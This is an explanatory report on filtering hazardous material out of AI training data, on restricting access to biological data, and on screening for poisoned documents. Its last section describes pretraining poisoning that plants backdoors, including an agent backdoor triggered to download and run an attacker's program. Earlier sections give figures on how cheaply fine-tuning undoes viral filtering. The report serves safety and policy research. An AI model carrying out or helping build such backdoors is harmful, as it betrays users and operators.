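Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested a filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had no labelled documents, so the researchers generated examples with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version without the usual refusals produced the harmful text by answering hazardous questions from the WMDP benchmark, and the ordinary model produced the harmless text by answering chemistry and biology questions from a general-knowledge test.

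The researchers tried six kinds of classifier, from a simple search for hazardous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules. They scored most of them by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Sonnet scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

The researchers then trained pairs of medium-sized models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents. Filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. It caused no significant drop on tests of science, mathematics, code, prose or general knowledge.

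By the same calculation, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% and 50% of the advantage on multiple-choice questions, although the two projects used different questions. Anthropic's unfiltered model scored less than nine percentage points above chance, so the experiment gives little indication of how much a far more knowledgeable model would retain. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter removed.

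### Why a good filter still makes millions of mistakes

Hazardous documents are rare, so even an accurate filter can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose a corpus contains 1 billion documents and 0.1% of them, or 1 million, are hazardous. A filter with 95% recall catches 950,000 of these and leaves 50,000 in the corpus. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9.99 million of the 999 million harmless documents, so only about one flagged document in 12 is hazardous.

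Checking the flagged documents at two minutes each would take about 200 people a full year, so the developer has to delete them unread, change the flagging threshold, or add another automatic check.

The table shows what these changes could do. The error rates below the first row are invented, but they follow the usual pattern. The second stage examines only the documents the first stage flagged. It confirms 95% of the hazardous ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless ones.

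| Filter | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 95% recall, 1% false positive rate | 50,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Lower threshold: 99% recall, 5% false positive rate | 10,000 | 49,950,000 |
| Higher threshold: 80% recall, 0.1% false positive rate | 200,000 | 999,000 |
| Original, then second stage | 97,500 | 499,500 |
| Lower threshold, then second stage | 59,500 | 2,497,500 |

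Adding a second stage to the original filter saves 95% of the harmless documents that the filter alone would have removed, but almost doubles the number of hazardous ones left. The second stage cannot catch hazardous documents that the first stage let through, so it works best after a first stage that flags more documents. In the last row, this combination removes a quarter as many harmless documents as the original filter and leaves only slightly more hazardous ones. The second stage has to examine about 51 million documents, 5% of the corpus, so it can be a larger and slower model.

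The calculation also assumes that the second stage performs as well on real documents as in its tests, which Chen and colleagues found is not always true. When they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet recheck the documents that the smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Sonnet had the best test score of any classifier, but the test documents were synthetic, and the researchers suspect that real web pages were too different from them.

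A second check can work when it has more context than the first. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a classifier that scans users' conversations for nuclear weapons content. The classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of current events, but a later step cleared them by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The equivalent for a training corpus might be to review a whole website before judging one of its pages.

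A filter's published precision can be higher than its precision on a real corpus. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, but more than a third of the test documents were examples of hazardous text. The blocklist removed 8.42% of the real corpus, so if only 0.1% of that corpus had been hazardous, at most 1.2% of the removed documents could have been hazardous. A certificate should therefore give the false positive rate on ordinary documents, which does not depend on how many hazardous documents the tester included.

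The damage that 50,000 missed documents would do is hard to estimate. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, filtering out the Spanish but deliberately leaving some in. The models' Spanish improved quickly when even a few stories slipped through. A language is probably an unusually hard case, since almost any Spanish story teaches some Spanish, whereas a particular laboratory method may appear in only a handful of papers. But Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern with medicine, where a small increase in labelling errors made their filter much less effective.

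### Hazardous text from prompts and searches

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, supplying the abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking did not, even though the abstract contained the answer. No combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

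The same thing happens when a model with a search tool finds the paper by itself. The researchers argue that the model adds little in this case, because a person with such a tool could read the paper directly. This is fair for the questions they tested, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. It is less convincing for a model that can compare 20 papers and explain why an experiment failed. Filtering might still weaken that kind of help, because the model would lack an expert's background knowledge, but this test does not measure that.

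Hazardous text that a steward removes from a corpus may still be available online. If a model can search the web, the value of a certified corpus depends partly on how much hazardous text remains there and on whether anything blocks the model from reading it.

### Lost science and small models

Filtering also removes useful knowledge, mostly in the fields closest to the hazard. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents, their largest models became worse at predicting correct answers, and the decline was about 15 times as large on biology questions as on general ones.

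Standard tests can miss the harmless knowledge a model loses in fields close to the hazardous material. To measure harmless biology, *Deep Ignorance* used school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics because they overlapped too much with the hazardous questions. That was sensible for the experiment, but the scores do not measure what a virologist would lose. A steward would need a separate test for each neighbouring field, preferably written by people who work in it.

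Broadening a filter does not necessarily make it much harder to undo. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia with biology filtered out. Undoing a filter that removed only biology articles took 85 million tokens of fine-tuning. Undoing a stricter filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science took 92 million, about 8% more.

The largest model in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's largest models, such as Reflection's Beam, which has 501 billion. Encouragingly, Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect as models grew, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) saw the same between 50 million and 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill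 from the few examples that a filter missed.

The tests are also only proxies for danger, since medicine differs from weapons development and a multiple-choice score does not measure whether someone could carry out a laboratory procedure. WMDP is flawed even as a test of knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions.

The amount of training needed to undo a filter also varies, from 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's work to about 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The models differed in size and training, and the researchers defined success differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, which may require less training than answering expert questions. A certificate that called a corpus "tamper-resistant" would be meaningless unless it also described the test used.

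Filtering seems better at keeping facts from a model than at preventing bad behaviour. Two earlier projects removed toxic text from training data and found that their models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to manipulate. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a model can be rude or comply with a harmful request without precise knowledge, and that it may need to have seen such behaviour to recognise and avoid it. A steward should therefore concentrate on removing technical knowledge that comes from a small number of documents.

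### Layered safeguards and models for vetted users

Supporters of filtering generally present it as one safeguard among several. In *Deep Ignorance*, the main weakness of filtering was that models could still use hazardous text given in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this but was much easier to undo than filtering. Models with both resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either alone.

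Filtering matters most for open-weight models, because monitoring and access control, two of the safeguards GovAI lists, no longer work when people can download the weights and run the model themselves.

Filtering may still add protection for a model that stays on the developer's servers, although there is a good argument that it is redundant. A monitor that could reliably stop the model from using dangerous text it found online could also stop it from using dangerous knowledge it learned in training. But no monitor is perfectly reliable, and someone could steal the weights. Rathi and Radford add that a filtered model would have to reason at length about a dangerous subject it did not know, giving a monitor more to detect.

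A developer could reduce the loss to science by offering most people a filtered model and vetted researchers a second version that had also learned the removed material. Rathi and Radford think the developer could add this material to the filtered model fairly efficiently, without training the second version from scratch. The custodian of the removed documents could supply them to the developer and check that only vetted people used the second version.

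Roland and colleagues gave one model several removable modules to avoid the expense of training and running separate versions for virologists, nuclear physicists and security researchers. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and added a small module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of computer code. Virology papers always updated the virology module but changed the rest of the model only about half the time. Most of what the model learned about virology therefore ended up in that module, and deleting it had much the same effect as filtering the papers out of the training data. The method needed one training run instead of five. The deleted knowledge was also harder to restore than after ordinary unlearning, although the researchers tested this with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning.

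Under this approach, the hazardous papers would stay in the corpus, so the certifier would instead check whether the developer had labelled them correctly. Someone would also have to confirm that the developer had deleted the right modules before releasing the weights.

### What a steward adds to in-house filtering

A large developer can easily afford a blocklist and a classifier, but has more trouble getting good examples of what to remove. Anthropic had to invent its test documents, and the classifier that did best on them did poorly on real ones. *Deep Ignorance* could use real papers only because WMDP's creators had already collected them. A steward could pay biologists, chemists and nuclear specialists once to label real documents, and use the labels for every developer.

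The labels would not have to be very detailed, even for token filtering. Rathi and Radford found that classifiers trained on labels for whole documents or sentences were only slightly worse at finding medical tokens than those trained on token labels. An expert could therefore mark a paper as hazardous without going through it word by word. The steward should keep some labelled documents secret for testing, because a filter trained on them would score misleadingly well.

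Shared classifiers would help smaller developers most, since few of them employ a biosecurity expert. But if every developer used the same classifier, every model would learn from the same missed documents. A steward could reduce this risk by maintaining two classifiers trained on different examples and by asking developers to report hazardous documents that both missed.

A steward could also hold the confidential blocklists. *Deep Ignorance* could print a random sample of 100 terms from its blocklist because the list covered only proxy knowledge. Keeping a blocklist secret would make it easier to hide deletions made for political reasons, so a few trusted outsiders should be able to inspect it.

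Before approving a new classifier, the steward would have to train small models with and without the filter and compare what they learned. Good test scores would not be enough, as Anthropic's experience with the second stage shows. A well-funded charity or agency could afford these runs. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* came to $476,000.

The forum post *Is there a safe version of the common crawl* raises the idea of a steward publishing one clean corpus for everybody. Because the original crawl is public, anyone could compare the two versions and extract the documents that the steward had removed. In the billion-document example, about one in 12 of those documents would be hazardous, compared with one in 1,000 in the original. After the second stage in the table's fourth row, almost two in three would be. LAION could safely let people compare its old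 and new datasets because the harmless items it removed hid the hazardous ones, but a precise text filter would remove far fewer harmless items. A steward could instead run its classifier inside each developer's own systems, although every developer would then have a collection of removed documents to protect.

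## Filtering and restricting biological data

Developers train some AI models on protein or DNA sequences instead of text. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and a genome as a much longer string of the four letters of DNA. A protein language model typically learns by predicting hidden amino acids, and a genome language model by predicting the next letter of DNA. Researchers use these models to estimate whether a mutation would damage a protein, or to design new proteins and genes.

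Biology lacks the established rules of mathematics or logic, so how good a biological AI model becomes depends largely on the amount and quality of its training data, according to *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard biosecurity report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026). AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed about 150,000 known structures before it could predict hundreds of millions. The largest version of Evo 2, a genome model, was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. ESMC, a protein model released in 2026, was trained on about 2.8 billion sequences, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026).

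### Why developers leave out viruses

A model that predicts which mutations help a virus evade antibodies could help a vaccine designer or an attacker, as could a paper on how a virus adapts. Developers usually release specialised biological models with open weights, so they cannot monitor how the models are used. Their main safeguard has been to leave data on viruses out of training.

The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences unique to viruses and any sequence from the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) but kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues,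 2025) reports that Evo 2's developers did not want to spread the ability to design viruses that cause disease in people. As a result of these removals, both models did worse on virus-related tests.

Viral sequences are easier to find than hazardous text because public databases record which organism each sequence came from. A developer can therefore remove them with a simple rule instead of a classifier. Deciding which viruses to exclude is harder. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* that developers have no expert-backed guidance on this and have to make their best guess.

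### What filtering did to ESM-2

Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers from the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, published a thorough test of viral filtering in October 2026. They trained ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models, from scratch at five sizes between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral data. They defined six sets of proteins to exclude, each of which lies inside the one before:

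- **Tier 0:** all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms
- **Tier 1:** all viral proteins
- **Tier 2:** proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes
- **Tier 3:** proteins from viruses that infect humans
- **Tier 4:** proteins from viral pathogens of concern
- **Tier 5:** proteins from influenza A

The researchers trained models with tiers 0, 1, 2 and 3 removed, but for the largest models they tried removing only tiers 0 and 1. Tier 0 made up 4.8% of the database and tier 3 made up 0.11%.

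In one test, the models ranked mutations by their likely effect on a protein, and the researchers compared each ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation by 0.124 across 31 experiments on viral proteins and left it almost unchanged across 186 experiments on other proteins. In another test, the researchers used the models' internal activity to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch once it folds. Accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points for viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points for others.

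Filtering reduced performance on viral mutations more in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but only 0.071 for filtered ones. On other proteins, both improved by about 0.23. Rathi and Radford saw the same trend when they filtered medical text, which suggests that the trend is not specific to language.

However, much of the loss came from one family of viruses, the Retroviridae, which includes HIV. The correlation fell by 0.342 on the six retrovirus experiments, compared with an average of about 0.07 across the other 25. Retroviruses were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any loss on this test. In the nine experiments on influenza's family, the correlation fell by 0.018.

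Filtering probably reduced performance most on retroviruses because the unfiltered models predicted retroviral proteins best. ESM-2 is fairly poor at predicting viral proteins in general, and a filter cannot remove an ability the model would have lacked anyway. A certificate for a filtered biological corpus should therefore report the effect on each virus family, because an average could make the filter appear to protect against influenza when it did not.

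### Undoing the filter for less than $80

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. The largest model matched its unfiltered counterpart at predicting hidden amino acids after 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, which costs $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. The ability to predict the effects of mutations returned sooner, for roughly $16 to $23. Recovery took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the amount used in pretraining.

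Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but they lost much less there than they regained on viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the models needed less than half as much computation to recover on pathogens of concern as on bacteriophages and unclassified viruses. They had already recovered on influenza A when the researchers took their first measurement.

The cost of recovery rose at least ninefold between 150 million and 650 million parameters, and at least threefold again by 3 billion. Filtering might therefore become a serious obstacle in a much larger model. But specialised biological models are much smaller than the leading language models, and the researchers acknowledge that someone might find a cheaper attack than full fine-tuning.

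There are other reasons for caution about the exact figures. The researchers trained each model only once, used a single model family and stopped well before the original ESM-2 training had. Longer training would probably have made filtering more effective, since the viral loss was still growing when they stopped. The tests measure knowledge of viral proteins, not whether anyone could use it to cause harm. The price leaves out the work of finding suitable sequences, which is reasonable because most of them are public.

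### Tests on Evo 2

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The tests measure how well a model predicts viral genomes, the effects of mutations and how deadly a virus is.

The researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses from one genus, a group of closely related species, but held back one species. Within an hour on one H100 chip, the model could predict the missing species' genome about as well as harmless DNA from its original training data. Fine-tuning on some genera helped less with predicting others. When the researchers held back a whole genus of papillomaviruses, much longer fine-tuning on the rest of the family only partly improved predictions. With herpesviruses, it produced no significant improvement.

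Fine-tuning Evo 2 for about 29 hours raised the average correlation between its predictions about mutations and laboratory results from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of an ESM-2 model trained without filtering. Wei and colleagues got comparable results without fine-tuning by using a probe, a simple statistical model that makes predictions from the larger model's internal activity. Evo 2 had apparently learned general patterns from other organisms that also apply to viruses, though this barely showed in its ordinary output.

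These abilities are still weak. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes a correlation of around 0.2 as far too low for reliable misuse. The paper's data on virus lethality covered only influenza A in mice, so the results may not apply to other viruses.

Black and colleagues fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans. It became much better at predicting those genomes but only slightly better at predicting 12 others held back from fine-tuning. On those 12, its advantage over a version fine-tuned on bacteriophages was not statistically significant.

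Black and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned model could identify mutations that help SARS-CoV-2, the virus behind COVID-19, escape antibodies, although it had never trained on that virus. It scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1, while the unmodified Evo 2 did no better than guessing. A tool built for this task scored 0.8, so filtering a general model does not stop people from identifying these mutations with other tools. There was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much of the lost ability fine-tuning had restored.

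All three research teams had expertise in both biology and machine learning, which many potential attackers lack. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them completely, and warns that language models can help people undo it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also warns that AI agents may help users restore abilities that developers filtered out. The need for expertise is therefore becoming a weaker protection.

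### Why a custodian could protect more than a filter

Each fine-tuning experiment used viral data to restore viral abilities. Anyone can download such data from GenBank and UniProt, the public archives of genomes and proteins. If a steward deletes these sequences from one developer's corpus, an attacker can still download them and fine-tune the finished model on them. A custodian that controls unpublished data could keep it from attackers.

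In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) apply the same reasoning to whole models. Someone with a model's code, its training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. Controlling access to non-public training data is therefore also a way to control access to the model, but only if the developer keeps the finished model's weights private too.

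The experiments partly support this argument. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others. Wei and colleagues found that knowledge of one genus transferred poorly to others. A model's ability with a particular kind of virus therefore seems to depend on data about that virus or its near relatives.

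But the genomes of a virus's close relatives are often already public. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on other species in the same genus restored its ability to make predictions about a species absent from its training data. A custodian that restricted access to another herpesvirus genome would achieve little while public archives hold thousands of similar sequences. It could do more good by restricting the genome of a virus from a group with few public sequences.

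The other promising candidate is functional data, which goes beyond a virus's genome sequence to record what changes to the virus do. For example, it might show which of 10,000 mutations weaken the binding of a particular antibody. Even the unfiltered ESM-2 models, trained on a large collection of viral proteins, were mediocre at predicting such effects from sequences alone. Wei and colleagues' probe needed thousands of laboratory measurements to work. Producing these measurements takes money and expertise, so an attacker who could not download them would have trouble recreating them.

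A good deal of functional data is already public, including the 31 viral experiments that Maiwald and colleagues used as a test, so the custodian would begin work after that data had been released. Its main suppliers would probably be universities. Steph Guerra, who led a report on AI and biological weapons for the research organisation RAND, told Axios that companies already keep much of their biological data private. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Guerra describes open data and tools, including those from academia, as more worrying.

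### The Biosecurity Data Levels

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a system for deciding what a custodian should hold. It sorts new pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it. Each higher level adds controls to those of the level below.

| Level | Data it covers | Access | Main technical controls |
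|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All biological data not listed below | Unrestricted | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genomes, proteins and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, download limits and alerts for unusual behaviour |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade diagnostic tests | Accredited users | Hardware keys and watermarks |
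| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use | A secure research environment, decoy records and live risk scoring |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than natural strains | Pre-screening | A secure research environment with facial recognition and a full record of provenance |

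The BDL names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are separate. If a laboratory studied a new bird flu virus, the genome alone would be BDL-1. Measurements of how well the virus attaches to the tissues of different animals could be BDL-2, and measurements of how it escapes human antibodies would probably be BDL-3. If the laboratory had found variants that spread better than the natural virus, data on them could be BDL-4.

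Several of the controls are meant to detect misuse after a user gains access. A watermark is a hidden identifier in a dataset that helps investigators trace a leak. A decoy is a false record that no legitimate project should need, so opening it raises an alarm. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that editing the data can remove a watermark and that a decoy could mislead an honest researcher.

The system applies only to newly created data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already online. BDL-1 therefore looks like the weakest part of the proposal. It would restrict each new viral genome while leaving very similar ones in the public archives, and the Evo 2 experiments suggest that those can often substitute for the restricted genomes. The higher levels cover functional data, which is scarcer and harder to replace.

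Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the detailed rules, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, using a simple tool from the board if possible. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the board itself would review the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private companies as well as government-funded laboratories.

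The definitions of the data levels still need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older American research rules for having scientists judge what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, because people interpret that phrase differently. Their own levels use the same phrase to describe what a model might learn. They expect the board to replace it with specific virus families, types of data and quantities, and those choices would determine how much data the system restricts.

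### Bringing the code to the data

At the two highest levels, researchers would work on the data inside a secure research environment instead of receiving a copy. Health researchers already analyse patient records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States.

A researcher first proves their identity and signs an agreement that limits use of the data to an approved project. They then submit code, which runs on an isolated machine with no incoming internet connection. Some environments publish a log of every job. A reviewer checks that each result does not reveal confidential information before it leaves the environment. For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would extend this check to dangerous sequences, laboratory instructions and advice on improving a virus.

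This kind of review works well when the result is a small table of statistics, but an AI model has billions of parameters, and no reviewer can read them to find out what the model learned. The model might reproduce parts of its training data, and it could be dangerous even if it did not. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore keep the weights of any model trained on highly hazardous data inside the environment. Approved researchers could still use the model there, but its developer could not release it with open weights.

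Large training runs also need far more computing power than most health research. Evo 2's largest version has 40 billion parameters, and training it took roughly 400 times as much computation as training the largest ESM-2 model in Maiwald and colleagues' study, judging by parameter and token counts. A custodian would need a cluster of specialised chips or a partnership with a large cloud company, whose systems would have to meet the same security standards. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data even from a system's administrators, would add expense. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that hiding data durably throughout a research project may be very difficult or impossible.

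The ESM-2 results suggest a cheaper arrangement for some projects, in which a developer pretrains a model on unrestricted data elsewhere, then brings it into the environment and fine-tunes it on the restricted data. Fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter model on the removed viral proteins took about a day on one chip. This arrangement would let a fairly small environment support useful vaccine research, though it would not help developers who need to mix restricted data into pretraining from the start.

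Small laboratories would still struggle to pay for their own environment. Bloomfield and colleagues propose that Congress fund a shared platform and that user fees help maintain it.

### Outbreaks, unrestricted data and unequal access

Restrictions could slow the response to an outbreak, when scientists most need to share data. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant, continuing outbreak. A blog post from the University of Virginia, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), examines how this exemption would have worked in early 2020. Scientists shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much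 of that functional research might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4, so an expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak would become.

An automatic exemption would be faster. The rules could allow data to be released as soon as health authorities confirmed that a new virus was spreading between people, and leave the panel to decide whether to restrict later data. However, the released data would stay public after the outbreak and could help someone model related viruses. That risk seems worth accepting for genomes and for the measurements that vaccine designers need. It is harder to justify for data from experiments that deliberately look for more dangerous variants, so an exemption should not cover every level of data equally.

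Another objection is that a model might learn dangerous skills from unrestricted data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models can already use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive, and say they would have to revise the levels if models could generalise far enough from such data. Maiwald and colleagues found some evidence of this. They took the 3-billion-parameter model trained without tier 0 and fine-tuned it on laboratory results for non-viral proteins only. In 16 separate experiments on viruses, this closed a third of the performance gap between that model and the unfiltered one.

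A custodian would still have protected the other two-thirds in that case, but the gap might close further as models improve. Researchers could keep testing this by training pairs of models with and without each type of data, as Maiwald and colleagues did for viral proteins, and the board could drop any restriction that made no difference. No comparable experiment has yet shown how much the functional data in BDL-3 and BDL-4 would add to a model, so the case for restricting it rests partly on the plausible assumption that a model learns most readily what its data describes.

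Access could also become unequal between countries. Epoch AI reports in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* that the United States and China together produce most of these models. Most data that would fall into the higher levels comes from the United States, according to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026). An American custodian could therefore decide whether a laboratory in Kenya or Indonesia can study data about a virus circulating there. National security concerns could make this worse. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want federal reviews of foreign access to high-risk biological data, and want the Commerce Department to consider export controls on some of it.

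Carter and Butchello argue that security rules must accommodate legitimate researchers in varied circumstances. Even a simple check can exclude some people. For example, GISAID, an international database of influenza and other virus genomes, requires an institutional email address, which an independent scientist may not have. For AI tools, they suggest giving more people access through a hosted service, which lets the developer monitor use without releasing the weights. A data custodian could similarly let people who cannot see restricted data query a model trained on it.

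Countries could also undermine the system by not joining it. If one government restricts a type of data and another lets its laboratories publish it, anyone can download the published version. Bloomfield and colleagues say the framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Until then, a national custodian could protect only data that laboratories elsewhere were not publishing.

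Scientists also have career reasons to resist restrictions. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), another post on the same blog, points out that universities promote researchers partly for releasing open code and models, and rarely give similar credit for a controlled release. A funder could change this by counting a deposit with a custodian as a publication.

### Adoption by December 2026

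More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on biological data after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. Axios reported that they had endorsed the framework itself, but Bloomfield and colleagues describe a more general call for controls. The levels also appeared in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, which Bloomfield, Black and colleagues published in *Science* in February 2026.

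No government or research funder is publicly known to have adopted the levels. In August 2026, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that the United States had no federal framework for judging the dual-use risks of biological training data. In June, members of both houses of Congress had introduced legislation to designate biological data a strategic national resource. That designation could encourage the government to produce more data as well as protect it, so it would not necessarily create the controls a safety custodian needs.

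Other new American policies concern laboratory research. In August, NIH (2026), the US government's medical research agency, published a draft biosafety policy that would extend its existing rules from genetic engineering to all biological hazards. A separate policy on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens drew complaints about vague wording, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Such rules may affect which hazardous data laboratories produce, but a custodian would also need rules on who may train models on the data.

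In January 2025 the US government introduced export controls on advanced instruments for analysing cells and molecules, partly to keep rival countries from generating large biological datasets for AI.

NIH already has many of the systems a data custodian would need. Its Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) holds human genetic data in tiers. Users of the more sensitive data must sign restricted-use agreements and get committee approval, and they can analyse the most sensitive data only in the cloud. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend extending this system to more of the biological data used in AI training. NIH could begin without waiting for Congress by requiring its grant recipients to use the system, but this would not bind privately funded laboratories.

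Bloomfield and colleagues are wary of copying dbGaP exactly. Its committees can take months to answer a request, and researchers have complained of arbitrary decisions that are difficult or impossible to appeal. NIH also funds much of the research it would restrict, so Bloomfield and colleagues prefer an independent board in the long run.

A small custodian for biosecurity data already exists. Microsoft researchers studied whether AI-designed sequences could get past the screening that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders, and judged some of the resulting data and tools too risky to publish openly. Microsoft therefore arranged tiered access with an outside body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, and the study still appeared in *Science*. The arrangement covers only material from that study, which its creators volunteered to restrict.

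## Screening for poisoned documents

A poisoned document is one that somebody has placed in a corpus to make the trained model misbehave. It differs from the other hazards, such as virology papers, because the attacker is trying to get past the filter and can rewrite the document until it passes. The document need not contain anything illegal, private or dangerous to read. It could be a blog comment that recommends one aircraft maker over another.

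Many attacks create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests do not reveal the problem.

### How many documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each corpus to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus, which would make large models hard to attack because even 0.1% of a very large corpus is a lot of text.

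The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

Gibberish is easy to measure but a narrow kind of misbehaviour. The researchers saw the same pattern with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, although further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. They did not determine whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training or whether more complicated behaviour requires more poisoned documents.

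Hu, Hu and colleagues reported on both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used three stages of clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. The table gives the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

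| Parameters | Trigger: an ordinary-looking file path | Trigger: a rare string of characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document, which was also harder to spot because it read like normal technical writing.

Judging by its document lengths, the second study used about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of its corpus), 2,000 times the 250 in the first. Much of the difference probably comes from what each backdoor had to do. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues needed an exact command to survive three more stages of training. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger, compared with 20.0% for a similar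 run with the full 0.1%. So 250 documents can be enough for a crude effect like gibberish but are probably too few for a command that must survive later training.

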